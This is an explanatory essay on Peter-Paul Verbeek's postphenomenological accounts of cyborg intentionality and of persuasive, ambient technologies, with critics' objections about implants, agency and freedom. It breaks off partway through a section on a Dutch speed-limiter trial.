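# Peter-Paul Verbeek on cyborg intentionality, ambient intelligence and persuasive technology

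## Intentionality, Ihde's four relations and the smart environments of the 2000s

Peter-Paul Verbeek (born 1970) is a Dutch philosopher who studies how technologies shape what people perceive and do. He wrote his papers on cyborg intentionality (2008) and on ambient intelligence and persuasive technology (2009) while at the University of Twente. He became rector of the University of Amsterdam in October 2022 and stepped down on 31 August 2026 to become president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, according to the university's *UvA rector Peter-Paul Verbeek appointed president of the KNAW* (2026). The InterAcademy Partnership's profile *Peter-Paul Verbeek* dates his term at the Academy from 1 September.

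Both papers belong to postphenomenology, the school that the American philosopher Don Ihde founded to study how particular technologies shape the relation between people and their world. In *Cyborg intentionality*, Verbeek (2008) set out to extend Ihde's account. He uses "cyborg" to mean an entity that unites human and nonhuman elements. Philosophers had long reserved intentionality for human beings, but Verbeek asked whether blends of people and devices can have it, and whether devices can have some version of it themselves. His answer describes three kinds of intentionality. He finds the first, mediated intentionality, already in Ihde, and adds hybrid and composite intentionality.

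A year later, in *Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology*, Verbeek (2009) turned to surroundings that sense people, respond to them and are sometimes designed to change their behaviour. The paper appeared in *NanoEthics*, and Verbeek linked its topic to nanotechnology by arguing that nanoscale technologies typically merge with the inside of the body, while smart environments merge with what lies around it. In his view, such environments require new conceptions of agency, freedom and responsibility.

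### Intentionality and intention

In phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that studies the structure of experience, intentionality means the directedness of experience at something in the world. A person always sees, thinks or feels something. Verbeek takes the concept from the existential and embodied branch of the tradition, the line of Karl Jaspers, Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and draws two conclusions from it. Because experience always has an object, one cannot understand human beings in isolation from the reality in which they live. It also makes little sense to speak of the world "in itself", since any attempt to grasp that world turns it into a world for us, which we meet through our own ways of understanding it. The second conclusion matters for technology because, if people only ever experience the world through some form of access to it, an instrument that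 alters that access also alters the world they experience.

The everyday word "intention" is narrower than "intentionality" and means a purpose or plan. Someone who means to buy milk has an intention, and that state has intentionality because it is about the milk. Someone woken by a thunderclap hears the thunder, and this experience also has intentionality, though it involves no plan. The same is true of most seeing and hearing, so intentions are only one kind of intentional state.

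The difference matters because Verbeek uses more than one meaning, and an argument that holds for one need not hold for another. In the 2008 paper, he almost always means directedness. In the 2009 paper, he writes that smart technologies help to shape "the intentions of people to act in a specific fashion", which is purpose. He then grants that objects lack consciousness and cannot do anything on purpose, and goes back to the Latin verb *intendere*, which he translates as "give direction". In that literal sense, he holds, technologies do have intentions, and he calls the direction they give to people's actions and experiences "material intentionality". This is a third meaning. In phenomenology, the one who has the experience is also the one who aims at an object. A speed bump, one of Verbeek's own examples, gives direction to the driver but perceives nothing and wants nothing itself.

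### Four ways of relating to a device

Ihde brought technology into phenomenology by asking what position a device occupies when a person experiences the world. Verbeek adopts four relations from Ihde's 1990 work and gives a scheme for each.

| Relation | Scheme | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human – technology) → world | Looking through a pair of glasses |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology – world) | Reading a thermometer |
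| Alterity | human → technology (– world) | Taking money from a cash machine |
| Background | human (– technology – world) | The hum of the air conditioning |

The arrow stands for human intentionality, and the dash for an unspecified relation between two entities. The brackets show which elements belong together, and their placement accounts for most of the difference between glasses and a thermometer.

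Glasses sit on the wearer's side of the arrow, because the wearer looks through them without noticing them and treats them in effect as an extension of the body. A thermometer sits on the world's side. Looking at it does not make a person feel the temperature; the person has to read the value it shows, hence the name "hermeneutic", from the Greek for interpretation. With a cash machine, attention stops at the device, which Verbeek calls the terminus of the experience, and the rest of the world is put in brackets. People don't give the air conditioning this kind of attention, but it helps to create the context in which they act. Its scheme therefore has no arrow, although Verbeek does say that intentionality can take place against the background of a technology. With each row down the table, the device is further from the person.

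Verbeek says that a device mediates human intentionality in every relation except alterity. It stands between the person and the world and helps shape the relation between them, either by opening a new way to access the world or by setting a new context. He counts this mediated intentionality as a first form of cyborg intentionality because the experiences are not entirely human, since people could not have them without the devices. Technology therefore partly constitutes the intentionality.

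That reason works well for the thermometer, since no unaided person perceives a reading of 12 degrees. It works less well for glasses, which mostly give short-sighted people the kind of view that others have without them. Verbeek seems to sidestep this problem, perhaps without meaning to. He uses glasses to introduce the embodiment relation, but lists binoculars, thermometers and air conditioners when he argues that mediated experience is not wholly human. A defender could reply that short-sighted people themselves could not have the experience without glasses, and that this is enough for technology to have a share in it.

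On any reading of the term, someone making a telephone call counts as a cyborg. Verbeek accepts this. He cites the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, for whom people have in a sense always been cyborgs because technology helped to make them human. Without writing, to take Verbeek's example, people would have interpreted things through radically different cultural frameworks. "Cyborg" therefore describes a condition that nearly everyone shares, and finer distinctions have to come from elsewhere. Verbeek looks for them in the dashes used to write Ihde's embodiment and hermeneutic relations. He thinks these dashes hide too much, and asking what they contain leads him to his hybrid and composite forms of intentionality.

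He says much less about the background relation. His examples include air conditioning and a refrigerator that switches itself on and off. By the time he wrote, engineers had been planning for some years to make such equipment much more active.

### Ambient intelligence in five layers

Ambient intelligence means surroundings with built-in, networked sensors and computers that detect people and respond to them. It began as an industrial programme. Aarts and Encarnação (2006), in *True Visions*, trace the term to a series of internal workshops in 1998, which the board of the Dutch electronics company Philips commissioned to imagine consumer electronics around the year 2020. The participants wanted to replace a world "fragmented with features" with one of integrated devices that are easy to use. The idea owed much to the computer scientist Mark Weiser's 1991 proposal for "ubiquitous computing",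 in which computers are spread throughout everyday surroundings. Philips opened a test facility, HomeLab, in April 2002. The European Commission also adopted the vision, for a research programme on information technology with a budget of 3.7 billion euros.

Verbeek notes that the backers of ambient intelligence emphasised different things. The Commission's advisory group on information technology stressed usability, meaning simpler interaction and more efficient services. Emile Aarts and Stefano Marzano, whose book *The New Everyday* (2003) set out the Philips approach, thought of ambient intelligence in social terms, as a system's capacity to interact intelligently with its users. They divided that interaction into five layers, each building on those below it. Verbeek uses a smart refrigerator to explain two of the layers, personalisation and adjustment, but the example can illustrate all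 five.

The first layer is embedding, in which the electronics disappear into ordinary things, here the body of the refrigerator and the food packaging, which carries RFID chips (cheap radio labels that a scanner can read without contact and that need no power source of their own). Embedding also has a social side, in that people can deal with the system by speaking or moving as they normally would. With awareness, the refrigerator reads the chips and detects that someone has taken out the last carton of milk. With personalisation, it builds a profile of what a particular person eats and suggests items for the shopping list, possibly with dietary advice. With adjustment, it adapts to circumstances as well as to the person, and Verbeek's refrigerator matches its menu suggestions to the time of year. For anticipation, Verbeek switches to a car that predicts the movements of other road users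 and adapts its speed. A refrigerator at this level would predict from a household's habits that the milk will be gone by Friday, and add it to the list on Wednesday.

The engineers' own version of the list is a little more demanding, as Aarts and Encarnação include "adaptation through learning" and "anticipation through reasoning". A refrigerator needs only a calendar to propose soup in winter, but to adapt through learning it would have to detect that the household never makes the soup and stop proposing it. Its later behaviour would then depend on its history with its users as well as on the rules its designers wrote.

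Verbeek writes that ambient intelligence is "not science fiction, but actual reality", and points to shop doors that slide open as people approach and to systems that detect fire. These are embedded in their surroundings and have a simple form of awareness, but they have no profile of anyone and anticipate nothing. Three years earlier Aarts and Encarnação, who had every reason to promote the idea, had conceded that its true realisation was "for the time being not within our reach". Verbeek allows for a gradual arrival, "bit by bit", and he thought the remaining step a small one. His claim is safest for the lower layers, embedding and awareness. For the upper ones he was mostly reasoning about prototypes and plans, which is sensible for an ethicist while designs can still change, but it leaves open how people would live with the finished products.

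### Persuasive technology and three devices

A refrigerator that lists what its owner usually buys is a convenience. It also becomes a persuasive technology if its makers design the suggestions to get the owner to eat less fat. The standard definition comes from the behavioural psychologist B. J. Fogg, whose *Persuasive Technology* (2003) applied the term to "any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviors". His earlier paper, *Persuasive Computers* (1998), had offered a simpler formula, an interactive technology that changes attitudes or behaviours, although it already defined persuasion itself as an attempt to change them. Under the 2003 definition, a device designed to change people counts even if it fails, but one that changes them by accident does not. A technology is therefore persuasive because of its makers' intention, in the ordinary sense of the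 word.

Fogg also excluded coercion and deception from his definition of persuasive technology, as Faraoni (2023) reports in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*. Some later writers dropped this restriction, and Faraoni cites one revised definition that covers systems which affect behaviour "in or against the interests" of their users. Verbeek relies on Fogg's book and describes persuasive technology as a further step beyond ambient intelligence, in which designers deliberately use intelligent systems and findings from behavioural science to get people to act in a particular way. The two categories only partly overlap. An alarm that sounds when an elderly person falls out of bed is ambient but does not try to persuade anyone. A computer game can try to interest players in joining the American army without sensing anything about the room.

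Verbeek argues mainly from three devices. The Persuasive Mirror is an experimental screen in the form of a bathroom mirror, which shows users how their face may look in future if they keep up their present habits. The FoodPhone is a mobile phone with a camera, meant to help obese people lose weight. Users photograph everything they eat, send the pictures to a central number and receive detailed feedback on the calories. The EconoMeter is a car instrument that shows drivers how their driving affects fuel consumption.

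The consultancy Accenture (2006) announced the mirror as a prototype that had taken 18 months to build. Two cameras beside a flat display supply the reflection, while webcams and sensors around the house can record visits to the refrigerator, use of a treadmill or time on the couch. Verbeek's mirror also discourages drinking and smoking, whose effects Accenture expected future versions to calculate. Users only have to look at the mirror, whereas FoodPhone users must take a picture at every meal. A similar service, MyFoodPhone, was already running in the United States and Canada in 2005. Its feedback came from clinicians, according to Digital Health's *Cameraphones help dieters keep track of meals* (2005). Verbeek does not mention MyFoodPhone or specify whether a person or a program responds to the FoodPhone's pictures. The EconoMeter is the simplest of his devices, and he lists it among the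 persuasive technologies unconnected with ambient intelligence.

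## Verbeek's two additions, hybrid and composite intentionality

The 2008 paper (*Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, DOI 10.1007/s11097-008-9099-x) derives both of its new forms of intentionality from the dashes in Ihde's schemes, which stand for unspecified relations. The dash in (human – technology) → world, the scheme for looking through glasses, doesn't specify how the wearer and the glasses are related. The dash in human → (technology – world), the scheme for reading a thermometer, doesn't specify how the thermometer and the air around it are related. Verbeek thinks Ihde tends to "blackbox" these connections because he studied relations between people and devices and paid less attention to the intentionality in those relations. Verbeek leaves out the alterity and background relations because he holds that only embodiment and hermeneutic relations ultimately involve a relation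 with the world.

Verbeek derives hybrid intentionality by looking more closely at the link between wearer and device, and composite intentionality by looking more closely at the link between device and world. Hybrid intentionality adds a fifth relation to Ihde's list, closer to the body than embodiment. Embodiment relations, such as wearing glasses, keep the dash in Ihde's notation. Hermeneutic relations, such as reading a thermometer, lose it, because Verbeek thinks the device in every such relation is already directed at something. Composite intentionality is therefore less a separate relation than a fuller description of the hermeneutic one.

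### Hybrid intentionality

Ihde's series runs outwards, from devices that people wear to devices that hum in the background. Verbeek extends it inwards, to technology that merges with the body. His examples are microchips that doctors implant to improve poor eyesight, antidepressants that change people's mood, and the artificial valves and pacemakers that help hearts to beat. He writes this "cyborg relation" with a slash:

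(human/technology) → world

Here "hybrid" means physical fusion, though the 2009 paper uses the word more widely. A person with glasses is an association of a human being and a device, but Verbeek argues that a person with an implanted chip is not, because "a new entity comes about". His criterion is whether the human "share" in an experience can be distinguished from the technological one. This is still possible when someone hears through a hearing aid, although the experience is not entirely human, but it is no longer possible in the cyborg relation.

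He does not explain how to tell the shares apart. The easiest reading is that one compares the experience with and without the technology. The user of a hearing aid can take it out, and whatever changes is the aid's share. But someone on antidepressants who enjoys an afternoon walk cannot suspend the drug's effect for a minute to find out how much of the enjoyment is due to it.

Verbeek also distinguishes technology that helps to constitute people from technology that physically alters them. Constitution means that what people are depends partly on what they use. A telescope makes someone an observer of distant planets, and its use makes the telescope a scientific instrument, though neither has to change physically. Verbeek calls the study of such effects posthumanist because it abandons humanism's picture of the human being while still concerning human beings. He calls the approach that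 deals with physical fusion transhumanist because an implant changes the organism itself and produces a new being, which some people even regard as a successor to *Homo sapiens*. Such a being could still use a telescope, which would then help to constitute it as a different "transhuman".

Verbeek connects the contrast to a 1999 lecture by the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who argued that humanists had always tried to tame people with texts, whereas technology now makes it possible to "breed" them. Sloterdijk wanted moral guidelines for that power. Verbeek's own examples are much milder. A pacemaker, for instance, alters one person's body, and that person's children do not inherit it.

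### Composite intentionality

Composite intentionality requires that devices themselves be directed at things. Verbeek defines technological intentionality as the specific ways in which technologies "can be directed at specific aspects of reality", and takes his main illustration from Ihde. Someone talking with a friend in a busy café follows the friend's voice and barely notices the cups and the other tables. A sound recorder does not favour the conversation, so the cups are much louder on the recording than either friend remembers. In this sense, the recorder has a different intentionality for sound than the listener's. Similarly, thermometers respond to temperature, spectrographs to the frequencies of light, and ultrasound scanners to the way objects reflect sound.

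When someone plays the recording, the two kinds of directedness add up. The listener attends to what the recorder registered, and the recorder registered the café. Verbeek therefore puts an arrow where Ihde had a dash:

human → (technology → world)

In composite intentionality, people are directed at the way a technology is directed at the world. The arrow that replaces the dash between technology and world is useful even for a thermometer. A thermometer in full sun shows the temperature of its own heated bulb, which may be well above that of the air. Someone who takes the reading for the air temperature is wrong about what the instrument responds to, and a dash cannot represent that mistake.

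When Verbeek attributes intentionality to a device, he means only that it is selective. He does not suggest that a recorder hears anything, and he puts "seeing" and "experience" in inverted commas when he applies them to instruments. A phenomenologist may object that this is not intentionality, because in phenomenology directedness is a feature of experience. Verbeek could answer that he uses the word in a weaker sense, and that a device's selectivity affects what people then experience. But selectivity is more common than his schemes allow. Sunglasses cut glare and binoculars shut out most of the scene, so by his definition they have an intentionality of their own, although they belong to the embodiment relation, where the device gets no arrow.

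Verbeek adds that some technological intentionality constructs reality rather than representing it. His example is the radio telescope, which produces a visible image of a star from radiation the eye cannot detect. This isn't a very good example, because the radiation reaches the dish whether or not anyone makes a picture of it, and astronomers can get the picture wrong, for instance by putting the star in the wrong place. Ihde's *Stretching the In-between* (2011) treats such imaging as translation and argues that human embodiment remains implicit in it. "Translation" seems the better word, since the colours of a radio image suit human eyes but its pattern depends on the sky.

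Verbeek finds clearer cases in art, where people can explore a technology's way of registering the world for its own sake. The Dutch artist Wouter Hooijmans photographs landscapes by starlight, with exposures of several hours. The prints show only things that last, and passing animals, moving leaves and ripples on a lake leave no trace. Verbeek calls this "augmented intentionality" and considers it the mildest composite form, because the camera expands a human way of seeing. He writes that the photographs show the world as it would look if people did not need to blink. This understates how much the camera differs from the eye, because someone who never blinked would still see a fox cross the field. The eye keeps replacing one view with the next, whereas the camera adds up the light of the whole exposure.

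He also compares the photographs to the "essential intuition" of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who varied a phenomenon in imagination to find its essential features. The comparison is loose, since a long exposure separates things only by how long they stay still.

De Realisten ("The Realists"), also from the Netherlands, made stereographs of identically shaped objects in materials that do not blend, such as wood and bronze. A stereograph gives each eye its own picture. Through 3D equipment, the viewer sees a solid, photorealistic amalgam that has no original. Verbeek calls this "constructive intentionality", and the name fits here because there is no object that the picture could misrepresent. The amalgam depends on both the photographs, which supply the views, and the human visual system, which fuses them. Verbeek writes that the artists "gave" the camera its intentionality,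 so a device's directedness can come from the people who set it up as well as from the way it works.

### Pacemakers, heart valves and cochlear implants

Hybrid intentionality is harder to apply because it combines two claims, that the technology physically alters the person and that nobody can then separate out its contribution to what the person experiences. *Adapting Ourselves, Instead of the Environment* (2023), a paper on human enhancement, treats bodily change and experience separately. It classes drugs and implants as physiologically embodied, and tools that feel like part of oneself as psychologically embodied. Verbeek's own example of the pacemaker shows why he needs a distinction like this.

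A pacemaker alters the body but does not present the world to its wearer, so it is hard to say which experience it contributes to. Its contribution may be indirect. Patients report more energy and less light-headedness, according to Ihde's *Medical Technics* (2019), and a flight of stairs may well look different to someone who no longer gets dizzy. But surgeons can also restore a patient's energy by bypassing blocked arteries with a vein from the patient's own leg, as they did for Ihde, and a vein is not a technology. More energy is therefore not enough to show that a person and a device have formed a new experiencing entity.

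Pacemakers can change people's dealings with the world in another way. Oudshoorn reports in *Hybrid bodies and the materiality of everyday life* that airport security gates, household appliances and even intimate contact can put the working of a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator at risk. An airport gate means something different to people with these devices than to other travellers. But the difference arises because they keep the device in mind as something with weaknesses of its own, which counts against fusion by Verbeek's criterion.

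The defibrillator can even fit the composite scheme better than the hybrid one. In Slate's *Patients should be allowed to access data generated by implanted devices* (2015), a wearer describes an implant that monitors every heartbeat and sends the data through a bedroom monitor to the manufacturer's data warehouse, "bypassing me altogether". The implant is directed at the heart, and whoever reads the data is directed at what the implant registers. The wearer is part of this relation only as the object being observed.

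A device also does not become part of someone's lived body just because it is implanted. Van Daal, de Kanter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Embodiment and regenerative implants* that recipients have to make it their own, which they do not always manage to do. About a fifth of people with a knee implant remain dissatisfied. People with mechanical heart valves have to take blood thinners and give up sports such as boxing, which can make them more aware of how fragile their body is. Verbeek makes it easy to overlook the difference between having a device inside the body and experiencing it as part of the body, because he uses "incorporated" both for glasses that the wearer no longer notices and for implanted technology.

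Van Daal and colleagues are most interested in new implants that the body breaks down and replaces with living tissue. They argue that existing phenomenological concepts do not capture what it might be like to live with these implants, and propose "entanglement" instead. Such implants also pose a puzzle for Verbeek's scheme, because they take fusion as far as it can go but eventually leave no technology to put after the slash in "human/technology".

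A cochlear implant should fit Verbeek's account better, because it gives the wearer access to the world. A processor worn outside the body turns sound into electrical signals, and electrodes in the inner ear pass them to the auditory nerve. In *Embodying a translation technology*, Kirk Besmer (2012) applied Ihde's and Verbeek's concepts to the implant. He found that they help explain the wearer's relation to the world, but that this relation "defies easy categorization". He argues that successful use involves a distinct form of embodiment and intentionality, and that this confirms and extends their analyses.

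A hearing implant could fit several of the categories. Its electrodes are inside the body, as in the hybrid cases. A practised wearer attends to the person speaking rather than to the device, as someone wearing glasses attends to the view. New users have to learn what the unfamiliar signals mean, which is more like learning to read an instrument. Wearers can also take off the outer part and, by comparing what they hear with and without it, quickly tell the device's contribution from their own, even though part of the device is permanently in the skull.

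One could replace the all-or-nothing criterion with a graded one. *Consent in flux* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, suggests that a device may become part of its user when it is highly integrated, responds to direct voluntary control and provides sensory feedback. A pacemaker does badly by this standard because the wearer neither controls it nor senses anything through it. An antidepressant also does badly, even though it is Verbeek's best example of human and technological contributions that nobody can separate, so his examples probably do not all belong to one kind.

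### Pavanini's objection

Pavanini (2024) makes a more fundamental criticism in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*. Postphenomenologists hold that people and technologies constitute each other, so there was never a finished human being to whom technology was added later. Yet Pavanini reads hybrid intentionality as presupposing something exclusively human that implants and drugs modify for the first time. He quotes Verbeek's conclusion that technology "has started to interfere explicitly with the nature of human beings" and that intentionality "used to be" one of the concepts reserved for the human realm.

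Pavanini counters this with the evolutionary accounts of Sloterdijk and Stiegler, for whom technology helped shape the human species biologically. The earliest secure evidence of stone toolmaking is about 3.3 million years old, half a million years older than the genus *Homo*. Once groups depended on such tools, individuals who handled them well had better chances of reproducing, and cooking later changed the human digestive system. A drug that alters the body is therefore not unprecedented. Pavanini asks what separates a modern antidepressant from a traditional medicinal infusion in this respect, or a high-tech implant from a denture or a tattoo.

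Pavanini also sees an inconsistency within the school. Ihde excluded medical drugs from his analysis because users cannot distinguish them from themselves in experience, and Verbeek has argued elsewhere that the method requires keeping people and technologies distinct. Pavanini adds that other authors, including Besmer, seem to have adopted Verbeek's concept uncritically. This criticism is hard to reconcile with Besmer's finding that the cochlear implant does not fit neatly into the categories.

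Verbeek's paper contains part of an answer. It opens with Stiegler's claim that people have in a sense always been cyborgs, and it describes the intentionality of someone on a mobile phone as "not entirely human either". Verbeek also distinguishes constitution from fusion. Writing, glasses and telephones have already shaped a patient who receives an implant, so the patient was not purely human before, and the implant adds a physical change. Even the remark about intentionality can be read as being about the concept. On that reading, philosophers used to reserve the concept for people, and "by now it has become clear" that they should not have done so.

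This answer leaves two problems. Verbeek makes a historical claim when he says that technology "has reached a stage" at which it interferes with human nature, but he does not explain in the paper why an old herbal remedy that changes people's mood would not count as such interference. He could drop the claim to novelty and count the remedy too. His talk of shares is harder to repair. If people and technologies constitute each other, a person making a telephone call is already partly a product of technology, so it is unclear what the human share in the call could be. Yet Verbeek needs there to be a human share in ordinary cases in order to say that implants make it impossible to find.

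The most promising solution is to define the human share relative to a particular device, as what a person already shaped by earlier technologies would experience without it. This comparison doesn't require anything purely human, which makes Pavanini's objection much weaker. But the same comparison is possible for a pacemaker that a doctor switches off or antidepressants that a patient stops taking. Hybrid intentionality would then differ from embodiment mainly in how slow or dangerous it is to remove the technology, whereas Verbeek wanted a difference in kind.

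### Ihde's partial cyborg

Ihde's essay on cyborgs, *Aging: I Don't Want to Be a Cyborg!* (2008), directly follows Verbeek's paper in the same journal issue. Ihde considers implants, transplants and prostheses as remedies for damaged and ageing bodies. His examples are similar to Verbeek's, but he never mentions Verbeek, so the essay is not a reply. *Medical Technics* reprints it with an epilogue about Ihde's heart surgery.

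Ihde describes himself as "a limited or partial cyborg". He has five tooth crowns. He cannot tell them from his original teeth when he eats, but when he touches them with his tongue, they lack the texture of a real tooth. He also has a stent, a small wire-mesh tube that keeps an artery open, and he has no direct awareness of it. The crowns are a problem for Verbeek's criterion, because the same permanent implant meets it in one activity and fails it in another.

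Ihde finds compromises where Verbeek writes of a new entity. Artificial joints wear out, and the patient loses more bone with each replacement. Hearing aids make speech easier to follow, but music no longer sounds the same. Ihde thinks dreams of complete fusion rest on a contradictory wish, which he had already described in 1990. People want the powers a technology gives them, but they also want it to become so much a part of them that they are unaware of it. Ihde thinks they can't have both, because a technology that gives people new powers also changes their experience. He sums up his own surgery with the words "Better to be partially cyborg than dead," and thinks that accepting implants means accepting such trade-offs, along with ageing and mortality.

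None of this refutes Verbeek, who does not promise superhuman powers and needs only some cases of real fusion. Ihde later moved a little towards him. In *Postphenomenological Re-embodiment* (2012), a reply to the philosopher Helena De Preester, Ihde accepted that advanced prostheses require a finer distinction between technologies that extend the body and technologies that the body incorporates.

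Ten years after the two papers, Ihde and the archaeologist Lambros Malafouris restated Verbeek's three forms without criticism in *Homo faber Revisited* (2018), although they gave the hybrid form only one sentence. They also denied that there is any "core" humanity that predates technology and that technology could enhance or threaten. This is close to the view that Pavanini would urge on the school.

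Ihde and Malafouris's main example, stone toolmaking, makes it harder to keep hybrid intentionality as a separate category. They argue that each stroke prepares the next and may reveal something new about the stone, so the maker is not carrying out a finished plan. The stone partly constitutes the maker's intention, and together they form an "extended intentional state". If they are right, the human and material shares are already inseparable in a craft more than three million years old, in which the stone never enters the body, so inseparability cannot be what sets implants apart. Ihde and Malafouris do not raise this objection against Verbeek themselves.

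## Agency, freedom and responsibility under persuasive technology

In the 2008 paper, hybrid intentionality required a device that had merged with the body. In the 2009 paper (*NanoEthics*, DOI 10.1007/s11569-009-0077-8), Verbeek argues more broadly that devices outside the body, such as a dashboard instrument or a telephone, can have a share in what their users do, and that this changes what it means to act, to be free and to be responsible.

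### Who acts when a driver follows the EconoMeter

Material intentionality, Verbeek's term for the direction that devices give to people's actions and experiences, depends on people. A device influences them only when they use it and fit it into their lives, and its design reflects what its makers wanted. When a driver changes gear earlier because of the EconoMeter, the driver's intentions combine with the direction that the instrument gives. Verbeek attributes the resulting action to a hybrid of human and technology, in which each shapes the other, rather than to the driver or the instrument alone. He thinks the Persuasive Mirror also does more than condition behaviour, because it affects the interpretations on which people base their decisions.

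Verbeek now uses "hybrid" for any ordinary use of a device that affects what someone does, although he does not point out that the meaning has changed. In the cyborg paper's terms, a driver reading a dial would be a case of composite intentionality, since the instrument is directed at fuel consumption and the driver at what the instrument registers. In *Morality in Design*, Verbeek (2008) uses "hybrid", "composite" and "distributed" for the same thing. He also writes that, strictly speaking, "technological intentionality" does not exist, because intentionality always involves people and devices together, whereas the cyborg paper had defined it as something a device has.

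The wider meaning suits a paper about everyday devices, but it no longer implies that nobody can tell the human contribution to an action from the technological one. Verbeek has to drop that implication because he later asks what each contributes.

In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) reject Verbeek's whole approach. In his writings from 2005 to 2008, they find an argument that moral agency is distributed over humans and technologies. Its three premises are that technologies actively shape people's lives, that humans and technologies no longer exist separately, and that technologies have intentionality.

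Peterson and Spahn accept that artefacts have large and often unforeseen effects, but they call the designer or inventor active and the artefact passive. They also argue that humans and technology exist separately, since solar-powered satellites would go on existing for decades if humanity died out. Verbeek presumably means something subtler, that technology helps to determine what counts as a subject or an object. Peterson and Spahn answer that this concerns only how people arrive at their beliefs. The Pope influences beliefs too, and nobody infers that he and other people no longer exist separately. Against the third premise, they describe a man-made path through an Alpine valley. The path promotes a particular use, but they think it would be deeply misleading to say that it has intentionality.

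Their own "weak neutrality thesis" holds that artefacts are never moral agents, or parts of them, and never bear responsibility. The neutrality is weak because artefacts can still affect whether an action is right or wrong. For example, pressing a button on a suitcase is wrong if the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, but may be harmless if it is empty.

Verbeek answered his critics in 2014, in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. He complained that they confuse being involved in moral agency with being a moral agent. In his view, neither a speed bump nor a human being is a moral agent by itself, because moral agency arises in relations between people and things. He holds that we can distinguish the two but should not separate them.

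Verbeek's main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. It presents the fetus as a possible patient, so parents who once could only wait now have to decide, and even refusing the scan is a choice. The developers of ultrasound did not set out to change how people decide about abortion. Verbeek concludes that human intentions cannot fully account for a technology's moral role.

This clears up the misreading, but it does not justify the word "intentionality". By then Peterson had replaced the path with the Matterhorn as his example, in Selinger's *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory* (2012), a symposium on Verbeek's book *Moralizing Technology*. Verbeek could easily have classed the path with the speed bump. Nobody made the mountain, yet it gives climbers new experiences, and its north face is the hardest to climb. Peterson was willing to grant artefacts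 some weak form of directedness, but he saw no moral importance in a property that they share with mountains.

Verbeek's emphasis on unintended effects doesn't distinguish technologies from mountains, which have such effects too. He makes a better argument when he says that technologies have an "intentional future", meaning that people can redesign them and change how they use them. This does distinguish a scanner from a mountain, but the difference lies in what people can do with the scanner.

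It therefore does not follow that a device has intentionality because it directs people. The word's origin in the Latin verb *intendere* does not show that everything that directs people has what phenomenologists or moral philosophers mean by intentionality. Defining intentionality as directing people is harmless, but it adds nothing to the claim that devices influence behaviour, which Peterson and Spahn accept.

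Verbeek could do without the word "agency", because his practical conclusions require only that devices shape people's intentions and that people can change the devices. Ibo van de Poel, another contributor to Selinger's symposium, compares technologies with laws and social structures, which also shape behaviour and are open to moral criticism without being agents. He adds that a part need not have the properties of the whole, just as the fact that a person can think does not mean that the person's leg can. Verbeek replied, correctly, that having a share in agency does not make a thing an agent, but his reply leaves unclear what that share consists of.

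### Freedom as a relation to influence

Opponents of automatic speed limiters complain that drivers who cannot speed no longer choose to obey the law. They fear a technocracy in which devices solve moral problems, and a public that grows morally lazy. Verbeek answers with an argument about what freedom is:

1. Technology influences practically everything people do. Drivers without a limiter are under the influence of fast cars, wide roads and gentle bends, which tempt them to accelerate.
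2. If freedom were the absence of outside influence, nobody would be free.
3. Freedom must therefore be something else, namely the ability to develop a relation to these influences.

He takes the third point from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how people shape themselves as moral subjects by working on their sexual passions. Steven Dorrestijn applied the idea to technology in a master's thesis at Twente. On this view, people are free when they understand how a device affects them and help shape who they become through it.

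The first two premises are plausible, but the third does not follow from them. They rule out only the most extreme idea of freedom, on which any influence destroys it. In his 2014 chapter, Verbeek describes Isaiah Berlin's "negative freedom" as the absence of external influences, but Berlin meant only the absence of interference by other people. A wide road influences a driver without interfering in this sense, so one can accept that technology influences everything and still hold that a limiter takes away a freedom that the road does not. *Morality in Design* comes close to this moderate view when it allows that some degree of freedom may be enough for moral accountability.

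Peterson called Verbeek's definition of freedom "Newspeak", after the official language in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Verbeek replied, also in Selinger's symposium, that he distinguishes freedom from autonomy and that his concept builds on Berlin and Foucault. This answers the charge that he made the concept up, but it doesn't show that his kind of freedom can replace the ordinary kind as a requirement for moral responsibility.

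How well the definition works depends on how a device influences people, and Verbeek distinguishes three ways. A speed limiter coerces, because it makes it impossible to drive above a set speed. The Persuasive Mirror and the FoodPhone persuade, by giving people feedback on their own behaviour. Seductive technologies make some actions more attractive than others, without forcing people or appealing to their thinking. Verbeek gives no example of seduction at this point, but his example of wide roads would fit.

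On Verbeek's definition of freedom, seduction can be a greater threat than coercion. It forces nobody, but it is easier to miss, whereas a driver who presses the accelerator and gets no response can tell that something is holding the car back.

Verbeek himself says that smart environments often influence people without their noticing. *Morality in Design* goes further and describes most technological influence as "pre-reflexive", meaning that it works before people think about it. People cannot take up an explicit relation to an influence they do not know about. If freedom means actually having such a relation, people are unfree most of the time. If it means only having the capacity for one, someone controlled by a hidden system still counts as free, provided they could respond if told about it.

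In 2014 Verbeek leaned towards the stricter reading, writing that people can develop a free relation to technology only when they make its influence explicit. He also wrote that the Persuasive Mirror does not so much mediate its users' intentions as "induce" them. Both remarks are hard to reconcile with his 2009 claim that freedom and technology are not at odds.

A definition of persuasion from bioethics would help Verbeek. In *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, Jacobs (2019) counts influence as persuasion only if people know that someone is trying to influence them and understand how. The influence must also leave their options open and serve their own interests and goals. Hidden influence is manipulation, and influence that removes all choice is coercion. By this standard, a room that changes people's behaviour without their knowledge is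 manipulative, however good its purpose.

Awareness is not enough for freedom, though, since a prisoner can think long and hard about the walls of the cell and still be confined. Verbeek also says that users should help to shape technology's effect on their lives, and his account needs this condition at least as much as it needs awareness.

### The Tilburg speed limiter

Verbeek cites a Dutch road trial as evidence that even a coercive device can leave room for freedom. Following Dorrestijn, he reports that drivers with an automatic speed limiter developed a quieter driving style and came to enjoy it. He writes that they gave up some of their supposed autonomy but gained a form of freedom by letting the system shape how they drove.

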